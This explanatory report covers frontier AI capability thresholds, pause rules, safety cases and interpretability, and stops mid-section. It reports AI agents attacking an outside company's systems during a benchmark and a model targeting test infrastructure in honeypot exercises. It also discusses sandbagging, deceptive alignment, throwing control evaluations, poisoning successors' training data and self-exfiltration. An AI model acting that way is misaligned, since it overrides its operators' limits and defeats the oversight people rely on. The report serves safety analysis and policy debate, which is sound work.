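# When an AI model crosses a danger threshold and its internals are not understood

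## Thresholds, tests and what it means to understand a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. They have also published policies on what should happen when an ability reaches a preset level. Some policies and laws contain a pause rule, which requires the developer of a model that reaches the level to halt its training, use or release until stated conditions are met. Whether they are met often depends on how the model would behave in situations that nobody has tried, and because of how models are made, developers have no reliable way to find that out.

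### How developers make a model

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because somebody wrote the code for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses this example to contrast ordinary programs with AI models in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, set more or less at random. Developers have it predict the next word in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network predicts text well. Further training rewards the answers and completed tasks that the developers want. People write the code that sets the network's layout, the choice of data and the correction procedure,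 but that code contains nothing about tipping drivers, honesty or sabotage. Any knowledge or aims the finished model has are somewhere in its parameters.

Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built", much as a gardener picks the plant, the trellis and the light but does not control the exact shape that grows. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used nearly the same image when talking to VandeHei and Allen (2026) for *Behind the Curtain*.

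Training also does not fully determine a model's aims, because rewards act on behaviour and different aims can produce the same behaviour on the training examples. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to be rated honest will receive the same rewards wherever the rater cannot tell a lie from the truth. Researchers call it misalignment when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

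### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires some action. Definitions of these thresholds are more exact than the term suggests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher level covers novel weapons that threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

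OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level for cyberattack. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). These definitions may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

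The threshold for automated AI research matters because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on all the other dangers before anyone is prepared for them. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, with two years' progress happening in one, as long as automated research was plausibly a substantial cause and the trend looked set to accelerate further. If a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine (three times the computing power, three times the efficiency), a year at double the pace multiplies them by 81.

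Testers can settle whether a model has crossed the cyber threshold by demonstration. In OpenAI's assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the machine underneath, which left little doubt. The threshold of doubled progress concerns a trend across a whole company or industry, and deciding whether AI produced that trend requires a judgement about causes.

### Able and inclined

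All these thresholds concern capability, which is what a model is able to do. Propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose. For example, a model that writes code inside an AI company may be able to hide a flaw from human reviewers in the software that will train its successor. Many human programmers could do that too, but hardly any do. Once the company knows its model has the skill, it has a reason to ask whether the model is inclined to use it, which the skill test doesn't measure.

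Capability and inclination can move in opposite directions. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which pair very hard hacking exercises with a tempting but illegitimate target, the security infrastructure around the exercise. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted that infrastructure in 56% of the tests. Astra, the better hacker, never did. OpenAI ran these tests in a simulated environment without its production safeguards, so the figures describe inclination only under those conditions.

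That last limit applies generally. A single working exploit proves that a model has a capability, but to show that a model lacks a propensity, a developer has to account for every situation the model might meet, including those in which it has more power or less supervision than in any test. Showing that a model lacks a *capability* is also harder than it looks, because the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's policy lists evidence that a model lacks the ability to commit sabotage separately from evidence that it lacks the propensity, among other things that could support a claim that the model will not do so.

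### Evidence from outside and inside

Most of what developers know about a model comes from behavioural evaluations, which are tests based only on what it writes and does. These work well for many purposes but badly for detecting deceit. Amodei compares using them for this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you would not want to rely on it.

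Many current models produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and this can be frank. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, instead of solving the task. One agent had noted that such an attack was out of scope, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen). But a model can also work out a good deal without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) classes written reasoning with outputs, as "black-box" evidence. White-box evidence comes from the model's internal computation.

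A developer who wants to go ahead has to assemble such evidence into an argument. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call the result a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break it into four parts:

- the objective, in their sketch a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths
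- the scope, for instance a model open to anyone with a free online account, with automated monitoring for misuse
- the arguments that the system meets the objective within that scope
- the evidence for those arguments, such as test results and reports from outside experts.

The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe.

The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, because it falls short of every capability threshold. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can no longer make that argument for the danger in question. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer can then argue that its safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe. The second argument is about propensity, and this is where a model's internals become relevant to a decision about pausing. Anthropic's *Risk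 Report* (2026), published in August, has to make several claims about propensity. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. It is hard to support a claim about unnoticed problems with a list of tests the model passed.

### What interpretability looks at

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, they change with every input. The developer can easily record all of them, but researchers lack a way to say what they mean.

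Researchers first hoped that each neuron, a single position in the list, would stand for one thing. Some neurons in image models did. Amodei describes a "car detector" neuron that responded to wheel detectors firing below it. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas, so researchers turned to combinations of neurons. The activations can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for a concept, and the further the arrow reaches in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

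A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction instead of a single neuron, which is called superposition. Two neurons, for example, define a plane with room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could place three concepts in that plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the reading along its direction is 1 and the other two readings are −½, so it is easy to identify. When two are present, their readings drop to ½. When all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most sentences.

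To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch the effect. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

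Superposition is a hypothesis, and one of the people who first proposed it, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, has recently challenged it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its original examples and that neurons looked jumbled mostly because of flawed network designs and weak tools. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that around 90% of what its neurons respond to comes down to one main job per response. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, researchers could study neurons directly and skip the dictionary.

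A probe is a cheaper instrument. Suppose a researcher wants to detect deception. They record activations while a model makes statements known to be honest and others known to be deceptive, then fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets. In the usual form it gives each activation a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as deceptive. The probe uses only one direction in the activation space and ignores everything else. That makes it fast enough to run on live traffic, and OpenAI already uses classifiers on activations to catch cyber misuse. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not what the model does with it.

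### Dallas, Texas, Austin

That requires a circuit, which is a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could answer "Austin" either because it memorised the answer from a similar sentence or because it worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

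Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment behind this example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a partial stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, replacing many of its neurons with 30 million readable features. They then traced how the features influenced one another for this one prompt. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to push the model towards saying "Austin". A shortcut ran alongside this two-step path, so the model was in a sense doing both.

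A map of a stand-in model proves little about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the original directly by changing its features. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to output a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". This last result is the most persuasive, because a purely memorised answer would have no Texas step to replace. It is also a hand-picked success, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

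### Three grades of understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone "understands" a model often mean different things by the word. The most modest sense is being able to detect one property, as a deception probe does. A probe can flag a lie as the model tells it, but it doesn't show why the model lied, and it may miss kinds of deception unlike the examples used to train it.

Explaining one behaviour goes further. The Dallas circuit shows how a model reached a particular answer, and a similar trace after an accident might show whether an agent misread its instructions or understood them and went ahead anyway. But a trace explains only the behaviour someone chose to examine, so it doesn't show what the same model would do if given its successor's training code.

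Much of the field's appeal came from its ambition to account for the whole model. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. This is a little less than a full wiring diagram, but it would have to cover just as much of the model, because its most valuable result would be finding no faults. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards understanding models completely, but Lindsey reported in December 2026 that its priorities had shifted substantially, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier, describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team.

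So "pause until we understand the model" could mean waiting for a tool that companies already use, or for a kind of understanding that two of the leading teams no longer treat as their main goal. When a frontier model has crossed a capability threshold and nobody can reliably read its propensities from its internals, should its developer stop, slow down, or continue with partial evidence? And if the developer should wait for understanding, which grade of understanding would be enough?

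## What pause rules require after a threshold is crossed, and what developers have done

Under a pause rule, a developer must decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that has, and, if work has stopped, when it may start again. How much the developer needs to understand about the model depends on which of these it is deciding.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

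To catch a model before it got that far, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger while a model would still need six times its current effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before it triggered the next one and still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger.

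If the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and keep training. If not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was in fact close to the danger level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down access to its parameters, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

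This rule was usable because a company can build and inspect ASL-3 safeguards such as protection against theft and filters against misuse. But deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold was harder than expected. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, and it then dropped the figure.

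### Safeguards around a model and safeguards inside it

When the danger is misuse, the adversary is a person and the safeguards are outside the model. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The developer can test these by having skilled outsiders attack them, then counting how many got through and how long they took. Someone may later find a new method of attack, so a good result doesn't hold indefinitely. But the developer can interpret the result without knowing the model's goals.

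With misalignment, the model itself would be the adversary. Some protection would still come from external measures, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access. The rest would depend on the model's disposition not to do harm. Outsiders can try to provoke a model into misbehaving, but if it behaves well, they can't easily tell whether it has that disposition or just didn't detect a good opportunity to do harm.

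Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds in *Safety Cases*. Inability means the model could not cause a catastrophe, control means outside measures would stop it, and trustworthiness means it would not cause one although it could. Deference, meant for much more powerful systems, means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. A developer can in principle support inability and control by testing what models manage to do. Trustworthiness, however, is a claim about what a model is inclined to do, and deference assumes that somebody has already shown the advisers to be trustworthy. A developer therefore most needs knowledge of a model's internals when judging safeguards against misalignment and when deciding whether to resume after a pause over misalignment.

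A developer who argues that a model is unable to cause harm does not need to know its motives. The developer can support the claim by giving the model extra training, better tools and many attempts, and showing that it still fails. Once the model crosses the capability threshold, this argument no longer works, and the model's motives matter again unless control measures are enough on their own.

A narrower version of the argument holds for a while. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report opens its misalignment argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model that can write a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, might still be unable to get one past human reviewers and automated monitors, even long after it has become an excellent programmer. But a model skilled at concealment might also conceal that skill, and the first limitation Anthropic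 lists is that its models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

Control has a similar weak point. To test the safeguards, a team has the model play the attacker and checks whether they catch its attacks. In *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, an online discussion from 2024, one participant argued that the test still works if the model knows the exercise is fake, as long as attacking is at least as easy in the exercise as in real life. Another replied that a model that recognised the exercise could attack badly on purpose and make the safeguards look better than they were. Both points seem right. If the team can make the model try its best, the test works without the team knowing what the model would choose to do if left alone.

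### The test for starting again

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a pause rule for the whole industry. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
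3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, analyses what went wrong and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett list the activities developers would halt, including providing access to similar models already in use, and compare three ways of telling other companies that a threshold has been crossed. They also examine four versions of the pausing scheme: voluntary pausing under public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor shared by all of them, and a legal requirement.

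For the fifth step, someone must decide whether the model has reached the safety threshold. Depending on the version, that could be each developer alone, the developers together, the auditor or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett don't define the threshold, but they suggest setting it higher than the level that triggers a pause, with harder and more varied tests. They leave to further research how well a developer must understand the capability and which precautions are adequate. They expect whoever decides to need discretion.

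They also don't define the level of danger that triggers a pause, but companies have since set the detailed thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated research described earlier. The test for resuming has received less attention. Anthropic now says a developer should have "a strong argument" before going ahead with a dangerous model, and lists what that argument will probably need.

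*Coordinated pausing* includes interpretability in its fourth step, when researchers might try to understand the inner workings of the failed model. In a footnote, however, Alaga and Schuett described the field as at an early stage and too slow to be practical during a pause.

### From an affirmative case to a strong argument

That year, Anthropic was more hopeful in its first policy, which sketched ASL-4, a level for models that had become the main source of risk in some area of national security, could survive indefinitely on their own in the real world, or would massively boost a malicious AI programme. For such models, Anthropic wanted enough progress in "interpretability, alignment training, and model evaluations" to make an affirmative case that the models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. This nearly made interpretability a condition,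 though Anthropic listed it with two other fields and called the whole sketch a guess. It also conceded that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally impossible to get at the time.

Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models" do.

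In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on a company blog. It gives three hypothetical examples of what an affirmative case might look like, which were not presented as policy. All three concern sabotage, in which a model undermines the tests or monitoring meant to keep it safe.

One sketch used interpretability to create what amounts to a pause rule with a trigger inside the model. Researchers would look for "features of high concern", directions in the model's activations that stand for something like the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them while the model ran. If the features became active more than a handful of times, the company would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. Researchers would also turn features up and down to see whether the model behaved differently when it classified its situation as a test.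 To check the method, one team would deliberately build misaligned models and another would try to expose them.

The trigger is useful only if the model can't commit sabotage without setting it off, and it is unclear how anyone would find the right features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* explains that the usual method learns features from examples in which they are active, but a feature of high concern is by definition almost never active in normal work. Researchers could learn it from the model as it was before safety training, from written records of harmful behaviour, or by prompting or disturbing the model until it misbehaved. In each case they would have to hope that the same feature would be active when the finished model misbehaved on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought they might gather enough evidence to think this likely, but hardly enough to be highly confident.

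In a reply, the sketch's side agreed that this was an open problem and suggested that a combination of features might work better than a single one, such as signs of harmful intent without any sign that the model is attributing the thoughts to a fictional character.

Grosse's other two sketches did not rely on understanding the model's internals. The control sketch assumed that the model might be hostile and relied on restricting its use, monitoring it with weaker but trusted models, and testing it with staged opportunities to misbehave. In the incentives sketch, the model would reason during training in a scratchpad hidden from the system that assigns rewards, and researchers would check whether deceptive answers earned more reward than honest ones. If they didn't, training probably would not have taught the model to deceive. However, a scratchpad may not contain all of a model's reasoning.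 Grosse concluded that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

In October 2024 Anthropic added to its policy a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it split this into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was set at fully automating entry-level research work. By early 2026, crossing it would have required an affirmative case. As Anthropic described it in February 2026, the case had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic did not mention interpretability in that description. Explaining how one has reduced a risk is easier than showing that a model will not attempt a catastrophe, which was the idea in 2023.

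Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In the May 2025 version, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". That promise did not depend on what other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strong arguments for safety are among the recommendations. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is close to the reasoning that Anthropic's 2023 footnote had excluded.

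The version in force since July 2026 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and they apply in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
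- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Several companies released models of similar strength in 2026, so the first situation seems unlikely, and the second requires Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals. If some competitors are careless and close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic can still pause for other reasons and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. It did delay its next large training run in November 2026.

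Anthropic now plans to run alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability once a model crosses the automated research threshold. The recommendations for the industry call for evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage, but don't name a method. They also warn that AI systems may by then be producing much of the research behind a risk assessment. Whoever judges the assessment should therefore consider that the models may have manipulated key evidence, a risk that applies to any method.

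### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's written promise to stop has been firmer. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two main levels for each danger. At "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At "Critical", it must also have adequate safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified what would meet that standard. For AI research, a model would be Critical if, for example, it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

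OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These terms may change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For a model that might reason its way around human control, the first safeguard Google DeepMind proposes is an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought. The company leaves to further research what to do once models can reason effectively in ways the monitor can't see. White-box evidence would be most useful at that point, but Google DeepMind does not require it.

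In these versions, none of the three companies makes interpretability a condition for continuing development. OpenAI's text contained the clearest promise to halt development, and Anthropic's current version makes delay depend on its competitors.

### ASL-3, and the first reports on sabotage

The first recorded case is from May 2025, when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but under its policy, being unable to rule it out was enough reason to act. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could follow the easier branch of the 2023 procedure, which was to turn them on and continue.

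It had also loosened some requirements shortly before. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. On May 14, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that a biological attack was more likely to come from misuse of the public product than from theft.

Anthropic described the safeguards as classifiers that blocked a narrow class of harmful information, and security measures such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Outsiders immediately tested the protection against misuse, which did not require examining the model's aims. According to *Claude 4 You*, an online commentary on the release, the research group FAR.AI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's protections across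 many requests. The commentary adds that the finding fell outside the official scope, which at first covered only biological weapons.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions of their own accord that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated this misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The assessment was a practice exercise because, as Anthropic noted in the report, Claude Opus 4 was below the AI research threshold and the result did not affect what the policy required.

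Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how it took six months, and information from hundreds of people, to produce 60 pages on nine ways a model might help bring about a catastrophe. Bowman also found that the standard approach, which rests on capability, alignment and control, didn't fit current models well. Without monitoring, Bowman wrote, these models could already "do a lot of quite scary things".

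By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its latest model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a sabotage report on the model, as it had promised to do for any new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covers eight possible pathways. In one, the model would do deliberately poor work on safety research, spread thinly enough to go unnoticed. In others, it would poison its successors' training data, copy itself out of the company, or sabotage decisions inside a major government.

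METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and considered several of its supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). It also wrote that it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence about a model already on the market, but a developer cannot have it before a first release. It is weaker evidence about the dangers the report mainly addresses, because a model could poison its successor's training data without causing any public incident.

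### The risk judgements of 2026

Six months of work per model could not keep up with the release schedule. Anthropic published system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, in June, July, September (twice) and November 2026. It handled this pace partly by comparing new models with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relied on the claims that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that it had no new worrying alignment properties. Comparison saves effort, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one.

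Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, drew on evidence from experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning out of sight. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitored training. Readers who took the first version to mean that the full system had withstood attack would have been too confident in it.

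Its overall ratings also changed. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 "very low". By September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", as the August Risk Report had. The policy does not tie either phrase to a probability, so it is hard to know how much worse "low" is than "very low", or what rating would have stopped a release.

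The August report gives the fullest version of the argument so far. Anthropic divides misalignment into known misalignment, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. For the first two, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. For the third, it expects safeguards to be only "somewhat likely" to work, so its argument depends more on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

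Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim that misalignment is very unlikely. Evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it unlikely. Experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad models and the particular training the current models received each make it somewhat unlikely. No single reason is enough to support "very unlikely", but together they can be, provided they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. That is open to question, because misalignment that the assessments cannot detect could have been present in the earlier models too, and then the evidence from those models and the alignment assessment would fail together. White-box evidence, which belongs mainly to the alignment assessment, could help if it showed something that behaviour could not.

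### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is for organisations that apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic judged that the model had crossed neither the higher biology threshold nor the automated research threshold, and that the misalignment risk was still low.

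The biology judgement relied on what people could do with the model. Teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task, either on viruses that infect bacteria or on rare-earth metals. There were two groups of 16 participants, and 13 people in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

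The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and accepts the verdict, but complains that Anthropic never said what result would have crossed the threshold. With each model, the numbers go up a little and the company decides that they are not yet high enough. Mowshowitz thinks this approach usually leads to good decisions but doubts that it would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

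White-box evidence played a larger part in the misalignment judgement. Anthropic ran automated audits, in which the model works through many scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools then went over each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 whether a given internal state, such as treating the situation as a test, was present and whether it affected what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort but objects that it says almost nothing about how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. So the internal readings could give Anthropic reason to trust an audit less, but could not show what the model would have done if it had thought the situation was real. The policy also doesn't set a score at which these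 readings would block a release.

The judgement about automated research is the most disputed, and it has little to do with the model's internals. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, so Mowshowitz objected to the decision that the model had not crossed it.

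Part of this disagreement comes from the definition. Speeding up research by a given factor does not necessarily speed up progress by the same factor, since progress is also limited by other things, such as computing power. In July 2026, Anthropic also decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI merely kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed, however large AI's contribution. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is little evidence of that. On this reading, an estimate of 1.9, or even 3, does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

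If Anthropic had decided the other way, Mythos 5.2 would have counted as highly capable. Any Risk Report covering the model would then have needed an outside reviewer if Anthropic had redacted important parts of the report. The company would also have had to consider whether either of its promises to delay applied.

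## The case for stopping until the model is understood

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after judging that its misalignment risk was low. Some researchers and campaigners think nobody can yet make that judgement soundly about a highly capable model, and that developers should stop building such models until somebody can. Few of them set out the whole argument in order, but their writings supply each step:

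1. Past some level of ability, a hidden fault in a model's aims could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo. As the investor Geoff Ralston wrote in *Stop!* (2026), "If we lose control, we may never recover it." This premise is empirical, a forecast.
2. Good behaviour under test cannot exclude such a fault. Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that a deceptive model should find it "quite easy" to "pretend to look aligned". This is partly logic and partly an empirical claim about what models can do.
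3. Only understanding the model could exclude the fault. Behavioural evaluations, in Hubinger's words, are "insufficient on their own". This is also partly empirical, because it depends on how well other methods work.
4. Nobody has that understanding. "The deep machinery of these minds is effectively opaque to human observers", according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This is empirical.
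5. Nobody should run so large a risk without excluding the fault. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", Scher and colleagues write. This is a value judgement.

Therefore, developers should stop until they understand the model. Two of the premises come from Hubinger, but he works at Anthropic, which is still building frontier models.

The evidence that a fault could be catastrophic is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, long expected AI to develop gradually and become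 safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Most of these estimates concern superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. A model that has just crossed a threshold for cyberattack may be far short of that. The argument applies to such a model only if its developer can't tell how far short it is. Scher and colleagues believe developers can't tell, and write that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

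Developers largely concede that they lack this understanding of their models. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment by what a reasonable person "with full understanding of the situation" would object to in a model's computation. Anthropic adds that this person might need interpretability tools "that may not currently exist", and that misaligned computation "need not be observable".

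The weakest step in this argument is the claim that only understanding the model can justify continuing. Anthropic instead combines several kinds of partial evidence, and a developer can also restrict and monitor a model whose aims it doesn't know. Scher and colleagues doubt that people could get useful work out of misaligned AI once it matched human abilities, or have good reason to be confident that they had. They offer this prediction about engineering as a first impression.

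### Hubinger's test of understanding

In March 2023, behavioural evaluations were becoming the usual way to assess a new model. Hubinger approved of using them to measure capability but worried about using them to judge aims, because a model might behave well during training and testing to serve some other aim, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

If testers suspect that a model is hiding its skill at hacking, they can train it further on hacking tasks, so that the training corrects each failure. The model should then show the skill, unless it can manipulate its own training. This method can't reveal a model's aims, because a model that only pretends to be well-meaning gets the same rewards as one that is.

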